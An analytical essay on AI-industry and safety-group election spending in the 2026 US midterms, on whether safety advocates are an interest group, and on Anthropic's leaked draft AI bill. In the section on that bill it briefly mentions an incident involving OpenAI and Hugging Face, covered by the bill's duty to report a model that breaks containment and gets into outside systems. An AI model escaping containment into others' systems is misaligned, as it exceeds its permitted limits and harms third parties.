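By September 2026 Public First Action had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Anthropic barred the use of its money on elections, Sledge reports. But a company that pays for a group's educational work leaves the group free to spend other donations on campaigns, so the restriction matters less than it seems to. The nonprofit passed more than $24 million to its three super PACs, by Koltai's figures, and most of that money's donors are unknown. Dario Amodei gave $1 million of his own.

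The side that wants AI companies to be more open also relies on secret donors. Voters know much more about who funded the attack on Bores than about who funded his defence.

Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that favours regulation, joined the election spending in June, saying it aimed to counter industry groups. It adopted the part of Fairshake's method that involves spending to defeat opponents. It spent more than $1 million against each of two candidates, Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from California, and Aaron Flint, a Republican in Montana, and both lost, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

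### What the advertisements said

Koltai looked at more than 300 online video campaigns. In Utah, Think Big told voters that the Democrat Ben McAdams had "fought back against MAGA", Trump's political movement. In Texas, American Mission called the Republican Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior". Leading the Future funded both advertisements. Public First's committees also ran advertisements that praised or criticised Trump depending on the audience. None of these examples mentioned AI.

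An earlier advertisement for Gober came a little closer, calling him a "Trump conservative" and mentioning "promoting American technology investment" to beat China, Gold reports. American Mission spent about $372,000 to run an advertisement for him across the district, according to The Texas Tribune (2026), and he won the nomination.

This makes sense if the advertisements are meant for voters, who in a Republican primary care a lot about Trump and very little about pre-emption, while the spending is meant to influence the candidate, who knows who paid. But this approach limits what the money can achieve. An advertisement that never mentions AI gives viewers no reason to wonder what the sponsor wants, and it can't make anyone like AI more. A candidate who wins on his loyalty to Trump also has no mandate from voters to block state AI laws.

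### The Bores primary

When Leading the Future named Bores as its first target in November 2025, he was one of many Democrats competing for New York's 12th District, a safe seat in Manhattan, and was far from being the front-runner. Weigel (2025), in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, thought the attack had given his campaign "a nice boost" because he could now present himself as the man the AI industry feared. The group kept advertising against him until the vote on 23 June, and some of its ads attacked his past work for Palantir.

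Public First responded by spending about $15 million in support of Bores. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) puts the combined spending of Public First and other groups that favour regulation at $19 million, compared with $8 million from Leading the Future.

Micah Lasher, a fellow member of the state assembly, won with about 39% of the vote. Bores had about 35% with most of the ballots counted, and Jack Schlossberg, a member of the Kennedy family, came a distant third (HR NEWS, 2026, *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*). Lasher had the support of the governor and the retiring congressman, and $10 million from former mayor Michael Bloomberg.

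In his victory speech, Lasher told both AI companies that he would not be "taking my cues from either of you". He had campaigned on AI safety himself, and he promised to pursue much the same agenda as Bores.

Leading the Future therefore got the defeat it wanted but not a friendlier congressman, and its spending may not have caused the defeat. Observers had expected Lasher to win, and AI groups spent about twice as much for Bores as against him. If Leading the Future had ignored Bores, Public First might never have spent so much on him, and he might have finished well behind. The attacks may also have lost him the last four points. One race can't settle this, because we can't know how it would have gone without the advertisements.

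The industry still gained something, because Bores has already written an AI safety law. He knows which clauses are difficult and has a reason to write another. Lasher may vote as Bores would have on every AI bill, but a legislator who can draft a good bill is worth more than a vote. An investor who expects Congress to regulate AI eventually could reasonably pay a lot to keep such a person out.

But the attack also caused problems that its backers seem not to have expected. OpenAI's employees objected so strongly that Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million, according to Bloomberg's account of the election, carried by NDTV Profit. Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said in October that he would not give again. That month Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

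### The November results

After the primaries, both networks mostly withdrew. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future eventually spent about $10 million on the general election, largely in safe seats (Stan 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

The industry's one big election risk failed. American Mission and Building the Future spent $4.8 million backing Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. She lost to Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline". Flint, who had $590,428 in support from American Mission, lost in Montana, and Laurie Buckhout, who had more than $500,000, lost in North Carolina.

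Even so, 41 of the 48 congressional candidates the network backed had won when Bloomberg published its count, and two races were undecided. In one of those, the Republican senator Cindy Hyde-Smith of Mississippi has since lost to Scott Colom, as CBS News' *Democrat Scott Colom wins Mississippi 2026 Senate race, flipping seat in upset* reports. The network's final record will therefore be 41 or 42 wins out of 48, which is 85% or 88%. Public First's candidates won 10 of 17 races, or 59%.

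These percentages are very weak evidence of what the money did. Suppose a donor backs 38 candidates who each have a 98% chance of winning and ten who each have a 40% chance. Even if his money has no effect, he can expect about 37 winners from the first group and four from the second, or 41 out of 48. These odds are invented, but they are plausible for a group that prefers safe seats. If his money raised each of the ten weaker candidates' chances by five percentage points, which would be a respectable result for advertising, he would gain half a seat on average, and luck could easily hide that.

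Public First's lower rate does not show that it spent its money badly, either. Its results included Wiener; Manny Rutinel, who shaped Colorado's AI law; and Valerie Foushee, who co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI. Foushee narrowly won her North Carolina primary, according to Bloomberg, after a Public First committee spent more than $1.6 million helping her. Outside money is most likely to decide a close primary with few other big spenders, so this may be the clearest case of either network's spending winning a seat.

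The national swing to the Democrats makes the effect of the money harder to judge. Most Republicans whom either network backed in the closest races lost, by Fortune's tally. Voters were angry about prices and an unpopular war in Iran, and those Republicans might have lost no matter who paid for their advertisements. It would be wrong to attribute either Graham's defeat or the wins in safe seats to AI money.

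Claims about the earlier primaries have the same problem. In March, Fortune (2026) carried an Associated Press report that the AI and crypto industries had "spent big and lost often" in Illinois. Leading the Future claimed victory there because Melissa Bean, a Democrat, won after it spent more than $1 million supporting her. But crypto and pro-Israel groups had also helped her, so three sets of donors could claim credit for her win.

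### Why the totals differ

Published totals for AI election money range from under $40 million to over $200 million. They mostly measure different things.

| Total | Source | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Over $200 million | CNBC (2026) | Money that the two networks said they had raised by July |
| $140 million | Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) | Money that Leading the Future announced for itself and its affiliates |
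| $80.8 million | Citation Needed | Money that Leading the Future's committees reported receiving |
| $79 million | Stan | Spending by all AI super PACs on House and Senate seats |
| Over $63 million | NDTV Profit | Public First's own figure for its spending on the midterms |
| At least $54 million | NDTV Profit | Leading the Future's spending on the midterms |
| $37.3 million | Citation Needed | Leading the Future's reported spending for or against particular federal candidates |

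The largest figures count money donors gave or promised. A group that wants to frighten politicians has reason to announce the largest total it can. Leading the Future said it had raised more than $125 million in 2025, but its filings for that year showed $50.8 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026). The rest may have been pledges, or gifts to the nonprofit, which does not report to the FEC.

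The smallest figure leaves out overheads and spending on races for state office. For example, Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida. Including transfers between committees would make the total too high, because the $20 million that the main committee gave to Think Big would count both when it moved and when Think Big spent it.

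By any of these measures, AI money was a small part of the election. Political advertising had passed $11 billion before polling day, so $79 million is less than 1% of the total. Fairshake spent $166 million, and Elon Musk alone spent more than $445 million. Leading the Future's donors also seek influence in other ways. In *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler put Andreessen and Horowitz's contributions at $116 million, mainly to Republicans.

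### Did the money frighten legislators?

Adam Kovacevich, a former Google executive who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that this spending is partly about "sending a signal to other politicians". Leading the Future is signaling that anyone who leads a push for regulation without the industry's input will become a target, while Public First is signaling that it will help them. On this view, the $8 million was aimed at legislators considering bills like Bores's, and the Manhattan seat itself hardly mattered.

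Deterrence of this kind would be valuable and almost invisible, because a bill that nobody introduces leaves no record. Its strength depends on how likely a legislator thinks he is to be the next target. Suppose an attack would cut his chance of re-election by ten percentage points. If he thinks he has a one in two chance of being attacked for sponsoring the bill, sponsoring it lowers his chance of re-election by five points, and he may well drop it. At a one in fifty chance, the reduction is only a fifth of a point, which he can ignore. Leading the Future attacked one candidate in the cycle and ended with just over $20 million, which would pay for two more campaigns of that size.

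Most of the known cases suggest that the money does not deter politicians from supporting AI regulation. Donalds accepted the network's help and then backed state AI rules that its donors oppose. McAdams, one of the Democrats who benefited most from the network, called for "federal guardrails" after the election and said that AI "could also destroy our kids". Lasher saw the attack on Bores up close and still adopted Bores's agenda. Democrats in the new Congress are planning dozens of AI bills.

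Governor Kathy Hochul of New York is the most plausible example of a politician who yielded to the industry's spending. She weakened the RAISE Act a month after Leading the Future named the act's co-author as a target, but she had other reasons to do so. Jimmy Panetta, a California Democrat who received nearly $600,000 of support, spoke after the election about "preserving American innovation and competitiveness". That is close to the network's position, but there is no evidence that he thought differently before.

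This evidence is weaker than it looks, because politicians who changed course out of fear would be unlikely to admit it. It also comes mostly from Democrats and from people who had already won. A Republican in a safe seat has more to fear from a primary than from the general election, and a few million dollars has the most effect in a primary.

The industry also needs to frighten only a few senators. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out after the election that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate". Democrats won't have 60 votes on their own, so the network can help block a bill by keeping a handful of Republican senators from supporting it. Saurav Ghosh of the Campaign Legal Center told Scripps News before the election that the spending was "absolutely going to pay off" once the new Congress met. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, told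 Bloomberg after the election that members would be much more frightened of voters than of the industry's money. The first close Senate vote on an AI safety bill will test these predictions better than the election did.

### A bigger issue, and a less friendly one

If the industry spent this money to make politicians avoid AI safety, 2026 was a bad year to try. In June, Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) concluded that the industry's groups had made AI more visible to voters while trying to influence the debate. Similarly, Bores told his supporters after losing that the "AI oligarchs" had wanted to make people afraid and had instead learned "how ready people are to push back" (WYSU, 2026).

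But the money did not create the hostility. A Gallup poll in September 2025 found that 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if that slowed AI development. In a poll for the public relations firm Edelman that November, 17% wanted more use of AI in everyday life. Leading the Future released its first advertisements about candidates in December. By then, Weigel reports, Democrats had won races by promising limits on AI, or by demanding that technology companies pay more for the electricity their data centres use.

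Public opinion seems to have hardened against AI during 2026. In March, 57% of voters told NBC News that AI's risks outweighed its benefits. In NBC's exit poll in November, two thirds said AI would do society more harm than good. The questions and respondents differed, so the gap between the two figures is not a reliable measure of change. On election day, voters also rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures.

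It is less certain that AI decided many votes. Blue Rose Research, a Democratic polling firm, asked more than 6,000 people about 39 issues. AI had gained more importance than any other issue but still ranked only 29th. In the exit poll, 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. Differences between the polls could explain the gap. The exit poll came months later and asked about AI together with data centres, which people may resent for their noise and their effect on electricity bills. It is also much easier to call something a major factor when a pollster asks about it directly than to rank it above the cost of living.

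Data centres and a year of AI-enabled hacking probably did far more than super PACs to turn voters against the industry, but the spending gave voters a villain. Fairshake had defended cryptocurrency, which few Americans own and fewer think about, so most voters had no reason to mind who was paying. Many more people have an opinion about AI, and a candidate can use an attack by AI billionaires to raise money and gain attention. This makes Fairshake's strategy riskier for AI companies, and may be why Leading the Future never publicly punished anyone else after Bores.

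Leading the Future plans to spend again in the 2028 campaign, and Guardrails Alliance has promised to oppose the candidates it backs.

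## Are safety advocates an interest group too?

Safety groups are an interest group by any ordinary definition, because they have rich donors and paid staff and try to influence laws and elections. The dispute is over whether anyone on their side stands to profit from what they ask for. Anthropic, one of the largest AI companies, is also one of the largest backers of AI rules. It supplied half of the $80 million that Public First Action had raised by September 2026. David Sacks, the investor who advised President Trump on AI, thinks the company wants those rules for its own benefit.

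### Sacks against Anthropic

In October 2025, soon after California passed SB 53, Sacks accused Anthropic of regulatory capture through fear and called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem". The Decoder reported that Anthropic's Jack Clark found the attack "perplexing". Clark said simple rules with thresholds to protect start-ups would help everyone, and compared disclosure to the labels on food and medicine. He also wanted to avoid the kind of harsh, reactive regulation that he thinks held back nuclear power.

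When Dario Amodei and Sam Altman called for a slowdown in September 2026, Sacks wrote, "People may be surprised by my response: go ahead", in a post quoted by the conservative site Townhall (2026). He argued that Anthropic and OpenAI have a duopoly at the frontier, don't need anyone's permission to slow down, and should "stop pretending antitrust law has to be suspended so you can form a cartel". He also thought slowing down was good business, because a damaging cyberattack would expose them to enormous product-liability claims. If they demanded their preferred rules first, he would see it as an attempt at regulatory capture. A day later, according to Asianet Newsable, he told CBS News that Amodei should explain how Anthropic can make AI safe or "step aside and let someone else lead it".

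A company's refusal to slow down alone doesn't show whether it is sincere about safety. It may want rules that hurt its rivals, or it may fear that a less careful competitor would overtake it. Slowing down together carries a legal risk, since labs already face an antitrust lawsuit that describes their plans as "self-serving", as Tom's Hardware notes.

Sacks has a better point when he objects to having outside evaluators police "competitors who aren't even at the frontier". A slowdown that binds every company would probably reduce the danger most, and it would also suit Anthropic and OpenAI best, because they would keep their lead. If only those two slowed down, the others would catch up.

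Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who complains that the labs want relief from antitrust and liability law, makes a similar accusation. In July he said that some companies hoped for "regulations to their advantage", Axios reported.

### Baptists and bootleggers

The economist Bruce Yandle gave this suspicion its best-known form in 1983. Some American states banned the sale of alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the ban on moral grounds, and bootleggers gained from it because their legal competitors had to close for the day. Politicians could vote for the ban in the name of morality and still please the bootleggers, without the two groups ever having to meet.

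The Baptists in such an alliance may be right about the harm, even if the form of the rule tends to reflect the bootleggers' influence. In 1977, for example, Congress in effect made new coal-fired power stations install equipment to clean their smoke, even if they burned cleaner coal from western mines. Environmentalists wanted less pollution, and the requirement let eastern mines with dirtier coal keep their customers.

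Marc Andreessen applied the idea of Baptists and bootleggers to AI in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He cast people who sincerely fear AI as the Baptists, and company heads who would gain from a government-approved cartel as the bootleggers. He wrote that people who earn a living by spreading alarm are probably bootleggers too.

A safety rule could protect large AI companies in at least three ways:

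- **Fixed costs.** An audit or a safety team may cost a small developer nearly as much as a large one.
- **Licences.** A large company can sell its existing products while it waits for a regulator's decision, but a start-up with nothing else to sell may run out of money.
- **Limits on open models.** A rule that makes developers answer for what strangers do with altered copies costs nothing to a company that never lets anyone download its models.

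Dickinson adds that officials find rules for a new technology hard to update, so an advantage that a company wins early can last.

### A worked example

Suppose a safety rule costs every AI developer $10 million a year, whatever its size. This invented example shows the cost as a share of revenue for three companies, with and without an exemption for those that earn less than $500 million.

| Yearly revenue | Rule covers everyone | Rule exempts revenue under $500 million |
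|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 20% | 0% |
| $600 million | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| $10 billion | 0.1% | 0.1% |

If the smallest company used to make a $5 million profit, the rule that covers everyone turns this into a $5 million loss, and the company closes. Suppose ten such companies close, with combined sales of $500 million, and the largest company picks up a tenth of those sales. If it keeps 40 cents of each extra dollar as profit, it gains $20 million from a rule that costs it $10 million.

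With the exemption, the small companies pay nothing and stay open, so the largest company is $10 million worse off. But the exemption doesn't help the $600 million challenger, which still pays about 17 times as large a share of its revenue as the largest company does.

A threshold based on computing power depends on the model, not on the company's income. It can cover a start-up that has no customers but trains one huge model. It also covers more companies as computing gets cheaper. If the price halved every two years, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost $25 million in four years.

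Rules can combine a compute threshold with a financial one. Anthropic's June 2026 policy framework starts at 10²⁵ operations, according to Quartz (2026). That is a tenth of California's threshold, but a developer would also need annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion, according to the law firm Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Few companies that meet either financial condition are start-ups in the ordinary sense.

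### Are the warnings an industry plot?

Until recently, most heads of the largest technology companies played down the danger of AI, which suggests that talk of extinction did not serve the industry as a whole. In 2016 Mark Zuckerberg described fear of an AI takeover as "more hysterical" than valid. Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea "overhyped" in 2018, and Satya Nadella of Microsoft told WIRED in 2023 that he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up". According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, Zuckerberg met Elon Musk in 2014 partly to persuade him to tone down his warnings, because he did not want legislators to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world.

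These companies did not need fear of AI to attract money. Nvidia's value rose from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion in the two years after ChatGPT came out, while Huang compared AI to a microwave oven. When California proposed a binding rule in SB 1047, large parts of the industry fought it "with all their might", according to the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. The complaint that regulation stifles innovation, which is common in the cases that Birhane and colleagues collected, does not rely on fear of AI either.

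This is good evidence against an industry-wide plot, but a single company could still exploit fear. Altman is the most plausible suspect. In 2015, the year he co-founded OpenAI, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". By September 2024, OpenAI was a large business that governments might regulate, and he did not mention extinction in a blog post that month about AI's future. His public statements fit two explanations. He may have used the danger to attract donors and staff and dropped it once it became inconvenient, or he may have changed his mind as he saw how the technology behaved.

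### The bill Anthropic circulated

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. The draft is better evidence of what the company wants than its essays are.

Under Anthropic's proposed bill, large developers would have to test their models, publish safety plans, protect whistleblowers and report major incidents to the Department of Commerce. Outside evaluators would review them regularly. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that developers could pay these evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent danger above SB 53's threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Even then, the Department of Commerce would have to persuade a federal judge, and no other agency could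 suspend the model. The bill would also override some state laws, including California's.

Safety advocates were angry. The legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan called the bill "astonishingly bad". The blogger Mowshowitz, in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, concluded that Anthropic seemed more afraid that the government would enforce rules against Anthropic than worried about whether the government could enforce them against everyone. Sacks attacked the bill from the other side, saying its lower threshold for frontier models would affect much of Silicon Valley and hurt start-ups, according to the Russian news report *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики со стороны специалистов* (2026). His objection is weak if the bill keeps the revenue and spending conditions in Anthropic's framework.

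Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, was more generous. He found the bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker in two important ways than the FRONTIER Act, the main safety bill in the House. Anthropic's bill gave officials almost no power to write further rules, and it made an emergency shutdown harder. He added that a president who disliked a particular AI company could easily abuse both powers. Anthropic has reason to worry about this, since the Trump administration banned it from the Pentagon in February and in June made it suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Bullock preferred Anthropic's bill on auditors, because it gave them continuing employment and more access to information.

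Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered the critics two days after the leak. He promised to rewrite the section on state laws and to look for ways to stop "evaluator shopping", in which a developer picks the most lenient auditor. He defended the danger threshold as the same one California uses, but said it was probably time to reconsider it. He also pointed out that the bill would let a court halt a lab's internal use of a dangerous model, not only a public release. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, welcomed that power but objected that the attack on Hugging Face would have fallen far below the threshold. He was right that the attack would not have triggered the power to block a model, but by Cimino's account OpenAI would still have had to report it, because the bill requires reports when a model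 breaks containment and gets into outside systems.

The bill looks closer to ordinary lobbying for a light national rule than to an attempt to crush small competitors, though it asks for more disclosure than OpenAI or Meta has asked for. A company trying to crush small competitors would ask for strict, expensive duties that they couldn't afford. Anthropic asked for duties that fall on the largest developers, itself included, and made it hard for the government to stop any of their models. Cimino also said that the bill leaves states' common law on liability in place. If so, Huang's complaint about relief from liability doesn't apply to the bill, though his complaint about antitrust does apply to Amodei's request for a waiver.

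Anthropic has asked for less regulation when that helps it. Abiri notes that it urged officials to remove "regulatory and procedural barriers to rapid AI deployment" in an earlier submission to the federal government. It also has unusual influence. About a week after the leak, Newsquawk (2026) relayed a report by Punchbowl that Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were close to proposing a bill on the risks of advanced AI, but that disagreements with Anthropic had put the agreement on hold. The company may have wanted a stronger bill or a weaker one.

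### Can safety work weaken oversight?

Sacks thinks that talk of safety leads to too much regulation, while Yew and Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that it can lead to too little. Yew and Judge are both affiliated with a safety research centre at Berkeley, so their criticism comes from inside the field.

Yew and Judge's main example is testing models for dangerous abilities. A company promises to add certain safeguards if a test finds such an ability, and it presents its tests as rigorous enough for the public to rely on. But when legislators propose binding rules, the company says the science of testing is too young. In his 2024 response to SB 1047, Amodei wrote that this was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Governments and universities then work on better tests, which makes the company's voluntary promise look more credible. Yew and Judge compare this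 to backburning, in which firefighters start a controlled fire to stop a larger one.

Critics also compare evaluators to the credit rating agencies that banks paid to rate the banks' own bonds. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests models for the government, often does not publish its results or reveal whether companies acted on them. Anthropic said in 2023 that its safety policy would not alter current uses of its Claude models.

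Yew and Judge explain how testing could replace regulation, but they do not measure how often it has. They do not claim that safety tests are useless or that companies are insincere. SB 53 supports only part of their argument. The voluntary safety frameworks did not prevent legislation, since legislators made them a legal duty, but the law requires little more than the leading companies were already doing. The White House Accord of September 2026 fits the argument better, because companies promised to hire their own auditors and no law followed.

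Sacks shares the concern about evaluators. He wrote that METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, was "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff", though he gave no details. A rule that stopped developers from choosing or paying their own evaluators would address his complaint as well as Yew and Judge's.

### Where the charge fits

Whether a safety rule would help the large companies depends on its design.

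| Rule | Who would gain commercially | How well the charge of capture fits |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure by large developers only, as in most of SB 53 | Their smaller rivals, slightly | Badly |
| The same duties for every developer | The largest companies | Well |
| Licences to develop or release models | Companies already on the market | Well, unless only the largest need one |
| Limits on open models | Companies that sell closed models, such as Anthropic | Well, even if the danger is real |
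| A compulsory slowdown for everyone | The current leaders | Fairly well |
| A light federal law that overrides state laws | All large developers | Poorly, because this is ordinary lobbying for weaker rules |

Of the requests companies have made, Altman's 2023 proposal to license powerful models comes closest to what Sacks describes. Sacks's main example, Anthropic's support for SB 53, is a poor one.

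He could make a stronger case by pointing to Anthropic's campaign to limit exports of advanced chips to China. Chinese companies give away models that compete with Anthropic's, so the limits would help Anthropic commercially as well as serve its stated purpose of protecting national security. The limits also cost Nvidia sales, so Huang is no more neutral than Amodei on this question. Sacks isn't neutral about start-ups either, because he invests in them.

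Smaller developers have their own reasons for suspicion. Cohere, for instance, objected when Anthropic proposed that the labs set joint safety standards, according to *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says AI needs no new laws or regulations* (Ingham, 2026). Leading labs that write a standard together can easily base it on what they already do.

### Who pays the safety groups?

Most safety non-profits sell no AI, so they don't profit from rules that hurt small developers. But they depend on a few rich donors. The largest is Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy, which distributes money for Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The couple have given away more than $4 billion, according to Forbes India's *Change agents*. The largest share went to global health, but they also pay for AI safety research, policy advocacy and some lobbying. *AI safety's funding wave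 is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that one of their grantees, Redwood Research, investigated OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face and runs on a $36 million grant.

They also fund journalism. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism pays for fellowships that place reporters in newsrooms. Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, a page in a public database of grants, lists about $26 million in donations since 2022. Coefficient Giving, which distributes Moskovitz's wealth, gave 89% of this, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gave 8%. Moskovitz and Tallinn both invested in Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021.

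In October 2026 Tarbell promised to spend $10 million on AI journalism by the end of 2027. *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (Tani, 2026) describes Tarbell as close to the AI safety movement. Its first grant, of $480,000, went to an NPR podcast by Kevin Roose and Casey Newton, and another NPR project will receive $250,000, according to *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). Newton had criticised AI sceptics long before the grant, so it can't explain his opinions. But a donor can influence coverage without changing anyone's mind, by choosing which journalists to support. Companies do the same when they fund academics who already agree with them.

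In a hostile opinion piece for The Blaze, a conservative outlet, Wilcox (2026) thinks the public should ask who finances reporting on AI. That is reasonable, and Tarbell's funders are easy to find. It is not easy to find out who provided most of the money behind Public First's super PACs, or who donates to Build American AI on the other side. The safety movement's charities are thus much more open about their donors than its campaign committees are.

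Moskovitz and Tuna have tried to remove their personal conflict of interest. In early 2025 they moved their Anthropic shares, worth an estimated $500 million that November, into a non-profit vehicle so that any large gain would go to charity. Their grantees could still benefit. Stan reports that Coefficient Giving's next $40 billion a year depends on two stock market listings. If a large part of the movement's future budget depends on the value of AI companies, its members have a financial interest in being lenient with those companies, or in preferring rules that favour Anthropic over its rivals. A halt to AI development would go against that interest because it would make the shares less valuable.

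### Subpoenas and personal attacks

In 2025 OpenAI sent legal demands for documents to at least seven non-profits that had criticised it, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). The demands were part of its court case with Elon Musk, who was trying to stop it from becoming a for-profit company.

One subpoena went to Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group with three full-time employees that helped draft SB 53. He says a sheriff's deputy brought it to his home during dinner while legislators were still debating the bill. Mowshowitz reproduces the requests in *OpenAI #15*. Several concern Musk, but one asks for all of Encode's funding sources and another for all documents about SB 53 or its possible effect on OpenAI. Calvin says Musk has never funded Encode or spoken to it, and he believes OpenAI used the lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics.

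Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had itself entered the case by filing a brief in support of Musk. OpenAI wanted to know who was paying for this and whether a competitor was involved. He said that deputies often serve such papers and that lawyers usually start with broad requests and negotiate narrower ones. He also said that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53.

Encode's brief gave OpenAI a fair reason to ask about Musk, but not to ask for every document about a bill that would regulate the company. Kwon may be right that lawyers routinely start with broad requests, but even a routine demand is a heavy burden for an organisation with three employees. Encode refused to hand over Calvin's private communications, and Calvin says OpenAI never replied to Encode's objection.

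OpenAI's case against the Midas Project, a small watchdog group, was weaker. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, says it had no part in the lawsuit, yet OpenAI asked for all its documents about OpenAI's governance and investors. Kwon answered that the group had campaigned on Musk's side against the restructuring. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reports that Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, agreed that Musk was "out to get us" but publicly criticised the tactics, which he said was "possibly a risk to my whole career".

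After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and issued a warning, Huang suggested that such warnings were marketing, and false rumours about Coxon spread online. Wilcox writes that Coxon's warning only looked spontaneous, because DEY, a communications firm, was seeking interviews for him the next day. The firm had also worked with prominent safety advocates.

Coxon may have planned the publicity in advance, or he may have needed help once reporters started calling. Some Anthropic employees, including Evan Hubinger, publicly backed his account. Wilcox does not claim that anyone paid Coxon to resign or told him what to write. If DEY did promote him, it brought his warning more attention, just as Nvidia's publicists do for Huang's reassurances when they arrange his interviews.
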